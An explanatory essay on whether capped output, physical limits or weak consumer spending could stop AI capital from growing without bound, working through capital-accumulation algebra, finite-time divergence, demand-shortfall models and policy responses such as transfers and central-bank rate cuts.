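# Can weak demand or physical limits stop AI capital from growing without bound?

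## How AI capital could multiply, and what a cap on output would do to it

AI capital is the stock of chips, data centres, robots and software that do work people used to do. Like other capital, it wears out, and firms use part of the economy's output to replace it and add to it. Unlike a lathe or a delivery van, sufficiently capable AI capital could do the work of making more AI capital. If machines could mine the ore, etch the chips, assemble the robots and repair the power lines without human help, their number could grow roughly as a population does. If each generation were also better than the last, their number could grow even faster.

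A common argument is that output must have a ceiling, because households want only so much and the planet has only so much energy and land. If it does, capital must have a ceiling too, because firms make capital out of output. A few lines of algebra can prove this. The proof doesn't establish whether the ceiling is just above today's output or a million times higher, or how quickly the economy would reach it.

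### Output, capital and saving

Output, Y, is the flow of goods and services an economy produces in a year. Statisticians measure it as real GDP, which corrects for changes in prices. Capital, K, is the stock of machines, buildings and software that exists at a given time and helps to produce that output.

People consume most of each year's output and set the rest aside as new capital. The share they set aside is the saving rate, s. (Growth theory takes for granted that all the output finds a buyer. A shortage of spending is a separate worry.) Each year a fraction d of the existing stock wears out or goes out of date, which is depreciation. Capital therefore changes at the rate

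dK/dt = sY − d·K

In an economy with a capital stock of 200, an output of 100, a saving rate of 0.3 and a depreciation rate of 0.1, firms install 30 units of new capital and scrap 20 in a year. The stock therefore grows by 10 units, or 5 percent.

Economists call an input accumulable if the economy can produce more of it. Machines are accumulable and land is not. Human workers are a borderline case because population responds to output over centuries, but firms can't have more workers produced on demand.

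### Why extra machines soon run out of workers

In a warehouse with ten drivers and ten forklifts, an eleventh forklift would mostly stand idle. Something similar holds for whole economies. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; published in the Annual Review of Economics in 2026), Trammell and Korinek put most of the models that economists use for this question into a common framework. Much of their survey depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is how readily producers replace one with the other when relative prices change. On their reading of the evidence, it is no higher than one today, so the scarcer input, labour, holds output back. Rich countries have kept growing because better technology has made each worker more effective, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, and capital has grown alongside.

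We can roughly estimate the strength of this brake by holding the workforce and technology fixed and assuming that output is proportional to K^α, where K is the capital stock and α is capital's share of income, currently about a third. Doubling the capital stock then doubles depreciation but raises output, and with it investment, by only 26 percent. If investment starts at twice depreciation, the two become equal and growth ends once capital has grown 2.8-fold and output 1.4-fold.

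Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest version, Trammell and Korinek write output as

Y = A·K + B·L

where L is the human workforce, B is what a worker produces, and A is "how many machines a machine can build per year". The eleventh forklift now comes with its own driver. Doubling the machines doubles what the machines make, however many there are already, and the human part of the total shrinks towards zero. Capital no longer waits for anything that the economy cannot produce.

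This holds only if the machines can also build machines. In a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, which Trammell and Korinek simplify, robots replace people perfectly in making ordinary goods but less well in making robots. If robot factories continue to depend on people, robots raise the level at which output stalls but don't prevent the stall. Growth is sustained only if, given plenty of capital, one unit of robot labour in the robot factory produces more than one unit of robot labour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026) credits Jones and Tonetti with the related result that automation drives explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in the chain of production.

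Partial automation is not new, and it has not sped up growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about what this implies. Clancy, an economist, describes a model in which inventors must finish every task on a long list. Machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year and the displaced workers move to the rest, but inventions also get 1 percent harder each year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent, much as it did through the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive in that model only if automation speeds up a great deal or covers every task. Besiroglu replies that incomplete automation can still have a large effect. With three-quarters of tasks automated, he estimates, a tenfold increase in digital workers would match a doubling of all human labour, and firms can add digital workers by buying chips. The two disagree more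 about how long some tasks will still need people than about the loop itself.

The economy shows no sign of the loop so far. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour are still complements, that growth is not rising, and that there is little evidence of a takeoff led by capital goods in the supply chains for robots and computers. They add that this is weak evidence about the future, because the usual statistics would give little warning of a takeoff that began with automated research.

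### Steady growth, divergence and levelling off

Once machines do all the work and their productivity stays fixed, output is A·K and the capital equation becomes dK/dt = (sA − d)K, so capital and output both grow at a steady rate of sA − d. With s = 0.3 and d = 0.1, an A of 0.5 gives growth of 5 percent a year and a doubling every 14 years, while an A of 1 gives 20 percent and a doubling every three and a half years. If A is one-third, the economy does not grow, because investment only replaces the machines that wear out. Full automation therefore leads to fast growth only if the machines are also productive enough relative to what they cost.

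Growth is conventionally called explosive when it reaches about 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count it only if world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds from slumps. At the saving and depreciation rates above, growth of 30 percent would require an A of about 1.2, so a machine would have to produce its own value in ten months.

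Their own estimate comes from a model in which firms build two kinds of capital, ordinary equipment and AI workers, and both depreciate. They price an AI worker at about $15,000, based on hardware costs at the time and a best guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, a saving rate of about 20 percent is enough for explosive growth, and many countries save more. The estimate is weakest on software, since the price holds only if AI programs use computation as efficiently as a brain does.

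Nearer-term forecasts fall short of the threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so it does not include machines that build machines.

Growth speeds up if A rises as capital accumulates, for instance because a larger economy does more research and builds better machines. Write this as

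dK/dt = a·K^(1+p)

with p above zero. The growth rate, a·K^p, now rises with the stock. To find out where this leads, take the time the stock needs to pass from K to a slightly larger K, which is the small increase divided by a·K^(1+p), and add up these slices from the starting stock K0 to infinity. The sum is finite:

T = 1 / (p·a·K0^p)

Capital in this equation reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called finite-time divergence. With a = 0.1, p = 0.5 and K0 = 1, growth starts at 10 percent a year and T is 20 years. The first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. The doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into the 20 years.

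The table compares this path with steady growth at 10 percent and with an economy that grows at 10 percent until its output reaches a cap of three times the starting level. All three start with a capital stock of 1.

| Year | Steady growth | Finite-time divergence | Output capped at three times its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 6.7 | 400 | 4.7 |
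| 20 | 7.4 | infinite | 4.8 |
| 30 | 20 | – | 5.6 |

For ten years, the steady and capped economies would be indistinguishable, and the diverging one would be less than twice as large as either.

Growth models produce a p above zero fairly easily. The usual reason to doubt it is that ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. Erdil and Besiroglu take a published estimate of how fast that happens and find that accumulating capital and ideas together still gives divergence if doubling capital raises output by about 60 percent or more (an exponent on capital above 0.68). *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a finite-time explosion in data and output from the ordinary capital equation. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) subtract depreciation and find that capital diverges only if the exponent exceeds one and the stock starts above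 a critical size. In the worked example, subtracting a further 10 percent a year for wear would leave the economy with no growth at K = 1.

Growth can also accelerate forever without diverging in finite time. If A rises by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of the size of the capital stock, the growth rate climbs without limit but stays finite at every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns against confusing this kind of acceleration with divergence. If monthly growth goes from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and keeps rising in that pattern, the curve never becomes vertical, even though it looks as if it will.

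The best-known case of finite-time divergence fitted to real data is a curve for world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of past population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a few weeks ago. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The formula stayed accurate until the 1990s. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster thought that social, biological or ecological limits would prevent population from reaching infinity.

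The case bears on AI capital because a feedback loop had driven the curve. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people produced more output and more ideas, so labour was in effect an input that could be accumulated. The loop broke when richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra children, even though the planet was far from full. AI workers would restore the loop for as long as their owners kept using output to make more of them.

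### The ceiling on capital

Suppose that output can never exceed some level Ymax, for whatever reason. Then

dK/dt = sY − d·K ≤ s·Ymax − d·K

The right-hand side is zero when K equals s·Ymax/d. Above that level, more capital wears out each year than the economy can replace, and the stock shrinks. Below it the stock can grow, but ever more slowly as it comes close, and it never crosses. Capital therefore cannot settle above

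s·Ymax / d

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the bound on capital is three times the highest possible annual output. Chips go out of date sooner than buildings, which means a higher d, and with d = 0.25 the bound drops to 1.2 times. Saving more raises the bound but cannot remove it, because s cannot exceed one. Even if an economy invested all its output, its capital would stop growing at ten times Ymax with d = 0.1 and at four times with d = 0.25.

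The proof depends on machines wearing out, but not on how intelligent they are or who owns them. If machines never wore out, their stock could grow without limit even with output capped. It would grow by at most s·Ymax a year, however, so growth would be at most linear and the percentage growth rate would fall toward zero.

The bound is probably too high as a forecast of the capital stock. In the table's capped economy, output reaches its ceiling in year 11 with a capital stock of 3, while the bound is 6. Capital keeps rising after that only because the saving rate in the equation stays at 30 percent. Real investors would have little reason to double their stock of machines when more machines could not raise output, so capital would presumably settle closer to 3.

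The inference holds so far, but a cap on the value of AI capital does not itself limit the number or ability of AI workers. K measures capital in units of output, so a chip counts for what it costs to make, and a cheaper chip that does the same work counts for less. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that machine-learning hardware provides about 2 × 10^18 operations a year per dollar, and that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. On those figures, chips worth a trillion dollars have the raw computing power of some 67 million brains. If the price of computation halved, the same trillion dollars would buy the computing power of 133 million brains, with K unchanged. More efficient software would let those chips do even more work.

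The bound also doesn't specify how large Ymax is, which matters a great deal in the case of land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent, and treat land as an input that producers can economise on but cannot make more of. With full automation, the capital exponent in the earlier calculation rises from one-third to 0.95. If investment again starts at twice depreciation and technology stays fixed, growth still ends, but only once capital has grown about a millionfold, compared with less than threefold with the exponent of one-third. Growth slows from 10 percent a year to about 4 percent by the time capital has grown a thousandfold. This estimate is generous, because the exponent may not hold over such a range. Trammell and Korinek think that growth with fixed resources and fixed technology presumably cannot go on forever, and that resources may come to hold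 output back more strongly.

### Limits on level, on speed and on measured GDP

People have proposed different kinds of limits on the growth of AI capital. A level ceiling caps how large output or capital can become. The bound just derived is a level ceiling, and so is any fixed supply of energy. A growth-rate ceiling caps how fast output or capital can grow, whatever its size. It may come from the months it takes to build a factory, or from the time a crop needs to ripen, which adding robots doesn't shorten.

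Ord explains how a speed limit would constrain AI systems that design better AI systems, and the same arithmetic applies to machines that build machines. The limit is on the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. In AI research, he puts it anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software that surrounds a model, to decades, for developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to the stock. The stock therefore cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain per round. If each round multiplies the stock by the same factor, growth speeds up until the rounds are as short as they can get and is exponential from then on.

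A cap on the growth rate alone would not stop AI capital from growing without bound, since a stock that can at most double every year can still grow a millionfold in twenty years. A cap on the total size of the stock would do little to slow growth in the early years if it were far above the starting level.

Computing could multiply many times over while official GDP growth looked ordinary, because statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If a sector with a tenth of all spending doubles its production, it adds about 10 percentage points to GDP growth. Once its prices have fallen so far that it takes only a hundredth of spending, another doubling adds about one point. Clancy expects some sectors to see explosive progress, but thinks that if demand for their products does not expand dramatically, they will become cheap and "no longer count for much of GDP". A limit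 on measured GDP is therefore poor evidence of a limit on the number of machines, and a forecast of modest GDP growth does not by itself contradict a forecast of very rapid growth in AI capital.

Any finite ceiling rules out literal infinity. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes in the infinity; they expect the equation to fail before then. They disagree about how much growth comes first and how fast. The useful measure here is headroom, the number of doublings left between today's level and the ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that appeals to physical limits seldom include numbers that would settle the question. Besiroglu sets a similar test for whether a scarce resource would limit growth: the economy must depend on it, even advanced technology must fail to find a substitute, and great effort must fail to raise its supply by, say, a factor of ten.

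Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface (Trammell and Korinek). Ignoring the effects of waste heat, energy use could grow 5,000-fold, or a little over 12 doublings, before reaching that rate. This would take about 290 years at 3 percent annual growth and about 32 years at 30 percent.

The height of a ceiling affects the timing least when growth accelerates. In the worked example of finite-time divergence, the stock would become infinite in year 20. A ceiling at 100 times the starting stock ends growth in year 18, and a ceiling at a million times ends it about a week before the stock would have become infinite. A limit on the growth rate changes the timing far more. If the same economy could never more than double in a year, it would hit that limit in year 17, at 48 times its starting size, and would reach the millionfold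 ceiling in year 31.

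## Falling wages and a shortage of consumer spending

An old objection to automation is that people may not buy the extra output. Firms replace workers with machines, and the workers lose their wages. That income goes to the owners of the machines, who spend a smaller share of it. Firms then sell less, leave machines idle and stop ordering new ones. Output falls below potential output, which is what the economy could produce if it fully used its capital and workers. If this is right, weak demand could stop the growth of AI capital long before shortages of energy or land would.

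### Fish and coconuts

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas starts with an example from Tom Cunningham. On an island, a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. The workers spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. Each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

Someone then invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishers move to the coconut groves and keep earning wages. Fish become cheaper, so the workers may even be better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no other trade to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want a total of 200 fish and coconuts a day, but the machines could supply 10,000, so nobody has a reason to build more of them.

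The first invention did no harm because paid work remained elsewhere. Most past automation was similar. Farmers moved to factories, and factory workers later moved to services. Imas therefore ties the danger to AI that takes over many sectors within a short time. The example also assumes that the owners consume little. If they bought yachts, their spending would create demand for the people or machines that build them.

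### From lost wages to lost output

To put numbers on the problem, Imas uses the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends on consumption. In his example workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. Historical estimates support a gap of this kind, he notes, since wealthy households have already met many of their needs. The average for the whole economy depends on who gets the income:

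average propensity = 0.9 × labour's share of income + 0.2 × owners' share of income

Households also buy some things whatever their current income, which is baseline consumption. It rises as prices fall, but only up to a limit. The first version of the model holds investment at zero and leaves out government and foreign trade, so consumption is the only spending there is. Firms produce what they can sell, and therefore

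output = baseline consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

The division is there because each household's spending becomes another household's income, and that household spends part of it in turn.

Imas then supposes that AI cuts labour's share of income from 60 to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. The last two rows of the table follow from his figures.

| | Before AI | After AI |
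|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |
| Total wages | 60 | 2.6 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 50 |

The fall takes only a few rounds. At the old income of 100, households now want to spend 63.5 (the baseline of 40 plus 23.5). Firms cut production to match, incomes drop to 63.5, and households then spend about 55. Over the next two rounds, spending falls to 53 and then to 52, where it settles. The owners end up with 95 percent of all income, but this is only ten more than they collected before because total income has shrunk.

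Most of the slump comes from wages nearly disappearing. Labour's share could also fall without wages falling, if machines added to the owners' income. If total wages stayed at 60, output would be 102.5 with the same propensities and the new baseline. There would be no slump, but output would hardly grow, however many machines were available.

A common reply is that automation makes goods cheaper, so people can buy more with less money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, makes this point about households whose incomes have fallen. Imas's model includes this effect, and the result depends on how large it is. In his example, a 30 percent fall in prices raises baseline consumption by only 5 percent, because people want little more of what they already have. With labour's share at 5 percent, baseline consumption would have to double, to about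 77, to keep output at 100. If it grew more than 2.1-fold, output would rise no matter how far labour's share fell.

Low prices alone cannot cause a rise that large. A household without wages can keep buying only by using savings, credit or transfers, and savings and credit run out.

### "Ghost GDP" and the accounting reply

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a version of this argument in a memo written as if in June 2028. In it, companies adopt AI to protect their margins and lay off white-collar workers, who drive about three-quarters of discretionary spending in the United States. Sales weaken, and companies respond with more AI and more layoffs, in a loop with "no natural brake". US unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 percent from its peak. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence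 Crisis*, calls this "a scenario, not a prediction". Share prices still fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of the fall to the memo.

Citrini calls the extra output "ghost GDP", meaning production that adds to the national accounts but never circulates, because machines do not buy consumer goods. The trading firm Citadel Securities, in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), objected that this breaks the rules of accounting. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if measured output rises, at least one of them must rise too.

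The objection is correct, and it rules out ghost GDP as a lasting state. Unsold goods count for a while as investment in inventories, but firms soon stop making goods they can't sell. The objection does not rule out the slump, however. All output sold is somebody's income, but this does not determine how much is sold. In Imas's example, firms sell 100 and households earn 100 before AI, and both figures fall to 52 afterwards.

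Citadel Securities has a better argument about where profits go. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but what they don't spend can pay for new investment or taxes. The firm argues that AI could depress demand for long only if adoption sped up sharply, machines replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, investment absorbed almost none of the savings, and computing power grew without constraint. Citadel Securities trades in the markets that the memo had shaken, so it is not neutral, but its list is fair, and Imas's first model assumes most of these conditions.

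Capital Economics, in *On that AI "doom loop"*, thinks that Citrini generalized from single industries to the whole economy. If AI agents make travel agencies and insurance brokers unnecessary, those firms lose revenue, but their former customers can spend the money on something else. Capital Economics does see one plausible danger, which is that a few technology firms might collect most of the gains as excess profits and save them, reducing spending and income across the economy. Imas describes the same mechanism, but with rich households instead of companies. Capital Economics expects governments to respond by taxing the profits and spending the proceeds, and cites the pandemic as proof that they can act on a large scale.

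### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

Owners normally lend the money they do not spend on consumption or use it to buy assets, and the extra supply of savings pushes interest rates down. Lower rates then encourage firms to invest and households to spend. The natural rate is the interest rate at which total spending matches potential output. More saving lowers the natural rate, and as long as actual rates can fall with it, the economy produces a different mix of goods and services without producing less overall.

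But central banks cannot push interest rates far below zero, because cash pays zero interest and savers will not accept deposits that pay much less. If the natural rate is below this limit, interest rates cannot fall enough to bring saving into line with investment. Output and incomes fall instead, until people are poor enough to save no more than firms want to invest.

Imas adds investment and a floor of this kind in a second version of his model. The economy starts with output of 100, capital worth three years of output, and investment of 15. When labour's share collapses as before, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep output at 100. He considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, though machines that build machines might provide them. Without those projects, output falls to about 37.

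His figures fit a baseline consumption of 23 that lower prices do not raise, and firms that go on investing 15 percent of whatever they sell:

output = 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

Investment deepens the slump here because it falls along with sales. It drops from 15 to less than 6 a year, too little to replace the machines that wear out, so the capital stock shrinks from 300 to about 112. The ceiling on capital is still s·Y/d, but weak spending, rather than energy or land, limits output (Y), and it does so well below today's level.

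Imas does not expect any of this to happen. He thinks people will keep an advantage for some time in work that needs physical presence, trust or a legally responsible human, so labour's share should fall gradually and by less. People have also kept finding new things to want, and new products would give firms a reason to invest. He doubts that governments would do nothing while GDP shrank. He concludes that weak demand could push AI-driven growth towards the low end of forecasts without turning it negative.

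The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. In his static example, output starts to fall as soon as labour's share drops below 57 percent, three points below its starting level. A gradual transition would make the slump smaller but would not prevent it. If lower prices raised baseline consumption by half, the threshold would be 33 percent. The result depends much more on what people buy, what firms invest and what governments do than on whether labour's share falls to 5 percent.

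So far AI has added to demand. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) lists strong AI-related investment among the reasons world growth held up in the year before the energy crisis that began in late February 2026.

### How a central bank could turn the slump into a boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, compare the effects of AI with and without a response from the central bank. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. The owners of capital, a tenth of the population, value wealth for its own sake and save more as they grow richer. AI lets machines take over more tasks, which raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. Potential output rises by 10 percent once firms have built the machines needed to use AI.

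Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. The total of owners' consumption and investment then stays the same, and so does capital income. Capital's share of output has risen from 40 to 43 percent, so output must have fallen to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7 percent. Workers receive a smaller share of this smaller output, and their consumption drops by about 12 percent. Firms could produce more cheaply, but they do not expand because they expect weak sales.

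The same technology leads to a boom instead of a slump if the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed. Investment rises first, as firms build the new machines. Workers' consumption initially falls but later rises above its old level, because output grows by more than enough to offset their smaller share of it. By the model's formulas, the capital stock ends up at least 18 percent larger than it was, whereas in the slump it does not grow at all.

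The boom raises inflation at first. Automation reduces firms' need for workers, so real wages must initially fall to maintain full employment. Employers can rarely cut money wages, so prices have to rise instead. Later, productivity gains outweigh this effect, and inflation runs slightly below target. If the central bank refused to tolerate the early inflation, it would have to raise interest rates just as firms were replacing workers, and unemployment would rise.

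A second problem arises after the investment boom, when workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption and the natural rate falls below its starting level. In the basic simulation it stays well above zero. Fornaro and Wolf also simulate an economy in which safe bonds pay five percentage points less than capital, so the safe real rate starts at 0.5 percent. In that version, the interest rate reaches its floor. Output stays below potential, firms invest less, and potential output is also lower. A central bank therefore has more room to cut interest rates if they are high when automation begins.

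Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments pay part of firms' wage bills, or cut taxes on labour, and tax owners to cover the cost. This makes workers cheaper to employ, which restrains inflation in the early years, and gives money to people who will spend it, which supports demand later. But a subsidy paid while the economy is already at full employment raises consumption at the expense of investment.

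They call their choice of numbers highly speculative, and they do not predict a slump. A three-point rise in capital's share is also far smaller than the rise that would occur if machines did all work. A larger rise would require a larger fall in interest rates, making the floor on rates harder to avoid. But they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up long-run growth. If it did, firms would want to invest more and owners would feel richer and spend more, so demand might rise without any help.

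### Why no single firm would hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies would not stop laying off workers in time, even if they could see that layoffs destroy their own market. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving on labour, but most of the consumer spending lost as a result would have gone to its competitors.

If a worker costs $100 and an AI system does the same task for $30, the firm saves $70 by automating. The worker replaces 30 percent of the lost wage from other sources, so their income falls by $70. Because they spend half of any income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the automating firm loses $5 of those sales and its rivals lose $30. The cost of fitting AI into the work also rises steadily as automation proceeds, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the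 hardest.

A monopolist would subtract the full $35 loss from the $70 saving, so it would stop automating once fitting AI into the next task cost $35, which happens at 35 percent of its tasks. Each of the seven firms subtracts only its own $5 share of the loss and automates 65 percent. With very many firms, the figure approaches 70 percent, twice the level that would maximise their combined profits. Competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss it causes.

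No firm gains by limiting automation alone, whatever the others do. It would give up savings on labour and still lose sales as its rivals' layoffs left customers with less to spend. In the model, workers lose wages and owners lose sales, leaving both worse off than if all the firms had limited automation. More productive AI increases the excess automation because each firm hopes to take customers from the others by producing more. When all of them do so, the gains cancel out.

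Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate because firms save less by replacing each worker. This is a poor remedy for weak consumer spending. If pay fell almost to the cost of the AI, firms would stop replacing people, but those who kept their jobs would have little to spend.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies, and only a tax on each automated task makes firms automate at the level that is best for them jointly. The tax equals the loss that automating the task causes rivals, which is $30 in the seven-firm example. A universal basic income supports spending, but a firm benefits whether or not it automates, so its decision does not change. A tax on profits does not change the decision either, because it takes the same fraction of the firm's gain at every level of automation. Retraining workers and giving them shares in their firms both reduce excess automation but do not eliminate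 it, although retraining would eliminate it if displaced workers recovered their full income. Agreements between firms fail because each firm does better by breaking them.

In the basic model, owners spend nothing. If they spent half their profits on the industry's products, the seven firms would automate about 61 percent of tasks instead of 65 percent. However, a single-industry model is poorly suited to studying this effect because it leaves out whatever owners spend on other products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that an economy with many industries would do worse, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all of them. By the same reasoning, whatever owners bought would support sales in some industry.

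The trap is a weaker argument for a ceiling on output than its name suggests. In the basic model, firms always produce the same quantity and sell it at whatever price buyers will pay, so lost demand lowers prices and profits but leaves no machines idle. The trap gives firms a reason to install more AI than is good for them. Low profits might discourage later investment, but the model covers only one period, so it cannot show whether they would.

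### Who receives the income

In that model, a basic income fails to slow automation, but it does sustain consumer spending, as would any other way of getting income to people who spend it. Imas's first example gives an idea of the scale. To bring output back from 52 to 100, households that spend 90 cents of each extra dollar would have to receive 57 percent of all income. Wages give them 5 percent, so the other 52 percent would have to come from the owners, who would hand over about 55 percent of what they earn. This transfer would be a larger share of all income than governments in most countries now collect in total taxes.

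The example leaves out investment, so the true figure would be lower if firms invested some of the owners' savings. Leaving out investment also limits how far transfers can raise output in the example. Even if the high-spending households received every dollar, output would stop at 400, because they save a tenth of their income and nobody invests those savings.

Imas prefers to spread ownership. A sovereign wealth fund, a public fund that holds shares and other assets, could pay every citizen a dividend from the profits of automated firms, much as Alaska's Permanent Fund pays the state's residents. By the figures above, the fund would need to own about 55 percent of the economy's capital. He argues that such a fund would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies. He also argues that people should not be able to sell their stakes, because some would sell in an emergency or lose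 them to fraud, and then have neither wages nor capital. Wider ownership would also help if automation left the economy with too little saving, which causes output to fall in the "Robots Are Us" model by Seth Benzell and colleagues.

In a growth model, the shortage of consumer spending can be permanent. *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (Gries and Naudé, 2018) presents an early growth model with AI that limits demand. Almost all such models at the time assumed that firms could sell whatever they produced. In this one, households consume only out of wages. When AI can easily replace labour, progress in AI increases what firms can produce but reduces the fraction they can sell. Growth may rise or fall as a result, and GDP may even shrink if AI is a near-perfect substitute for workers. *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (Gries and Naudé,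 2020) keeps the limit on demand in a later model.

The shortage lasts in the 2018 model because nothing in the model can relieve it. Owners never consume, investment depends only on how many new products reach the market, and there is no central bank to cut interest rates and no government to tax profits or pay dividends. A real economy has these sources of relief, but they have limits: interest rates have a floor, very large transfers need political support, and a public fund takes years to build. Together they could still raise spending substantially without using up anything scarce.

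A shortage of consumer spending is therefore better seen as a slump that policy can end than as a lasting limit on AI capital. The slump could be deep, and could last for years if governments were slow or unwilling to act. Imas, Capital Economics and Citadel Securities all expect governments to act in time, but that is a judgement about politics, and the response to the pandemic is the only precedent any of them gives for action on that scale.

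## Whether investment can replace consumer spending

In Imas's example, machines stand idle because hardly anyone buys consumer goods and firms have no other customers. But if owners spent on new machines what workers used to spend on food and clothes, total spending would not have to fall, however little households consumed. A growing share of output would then be machines that firms buy to make more machines.

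As a matter of accounting, investment can replace consumer spending, because the national accounts count both as spending on output and have no minimum for consumption. Leaving government and foreign trade aside, consumption could fall from 70 percent of output to 10 percent, and firms would still sell everything they made if investment rose from 30 percent to 90. But this doesn't tell us why anyone would buy so many machines, or whether they would keep buying them year after year.

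### Investment adds capacity as well as demand

When a firm buys a robot, it adds to demand this year, as a household does when it buys a meal. But from next year the robot also adds to what firms can produce and therefore have to sell. In *Capital Expansion, Rate of Growth, and Employment* (1946), Evsey Domar, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, worked out how fast investment must grow for demand to keep up with this capacity.

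On the demand side, suppose people save a fraction s of their income and consume the rest. Firms can then sell everything they produce only if investment equals what people save:

investment = s × output

Sales can therefore grow only as fast as investment does. On the capacity side, the earlier growth formula applies: if all the machines are busy, the stock and what it can produce grow at sA − d, where A is output per unit of capital and d is depreciation. Sales keep up with capacity only if investment grows at the same rate:

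required growth of investment = sA − d

Domar left out depreciation, so his version of the growth rate is the saving rate times output per unit of capital. Spending on machines has to rise at the same rate as the stock of machines can grow, so constant investment is not enough, however large it is.

Suppose machines do all the work. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and owners consume 10 percent of output. Investment must then grow by 35 percent a year (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1).

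| Year | Capital | Output at full capacity | Investment | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 270 | 135 | 121.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 365 | 182 | 164 | 18 |
| 5 | 897 | 448 | 404 | 45 |
| 10 | 4,021 | 2,011 | 1,810 | 201 |

Consumption stays at a tenth of output, but it grows as output grows. If the same economy had consumed 70 percent of its output, its consumption would have started at 70 and grown by 5 percent a year. The economy that invests 90 percent consumes less than that for the first seven years, then more from the eighth year on.

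The economy that invests 90 percent of its output is also much more sensitive to a shortfall in investment. If investment stays at 90 in year 1 instead of rising to 121.5, firms can make 135 but sell only 100, so 26 percent of the machines stand idle. In the economy that invests 30 percent, a year of flat investment would idle only 5 percent. Steady growth below the required rate also leaves machines idle. If investment grew by 20 percent a year instead of the required 35, the share of machines in use would gradually fall to two-thirds.

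Investors would probably react if a third of their machines sat idle. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, explains why the shortfall tends to grow. A firm with spare capacity orders fewer machines, which reduces other firms' sales and leaves them with spare capacity too. The remedy is more investment, even though each firm is inclined to invest less. As Domar put it, "to eliminate idle capital, more capital should be built".

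Economists of the 1940s mostly explained the end of booms differently. They thought that investment could not keep growing at the required rate because firms would run out of workers (Boianovsky 2020, *Domar, Expectations, and Growth Stabilization*). Roy Harrod used the term "natural rate" for the fastest growth that the workforce and technical progress allowed. If machines could do all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit investment.

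Domar thought investment fell short because investors did not expect sales to grow fast enough, a diagnosis that would still apply under full automation. He proposed that the government guarantee growth at the required rate, using its own spending if necessary. If investors believed the guarantee, they would invest enough to make it come true and the government would not have to spend anything, which Domar called "full employment by magic". Alvin Hansen rejected the plan because he thought much investment depends on inventions, population and new territory, whatever governments promise about sales. A promise of 35 percent growth would also be harder to believe than a promise of 3 percent, at least until the economy had grown at 35 percent for a few years.

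Rapid obsolescence makes the condition easier to meet because firms must keep buying replacements. If a quarter of the capital stock went out of date each year, the required growth rate in the example would drop from 35 to 20 percent.

### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

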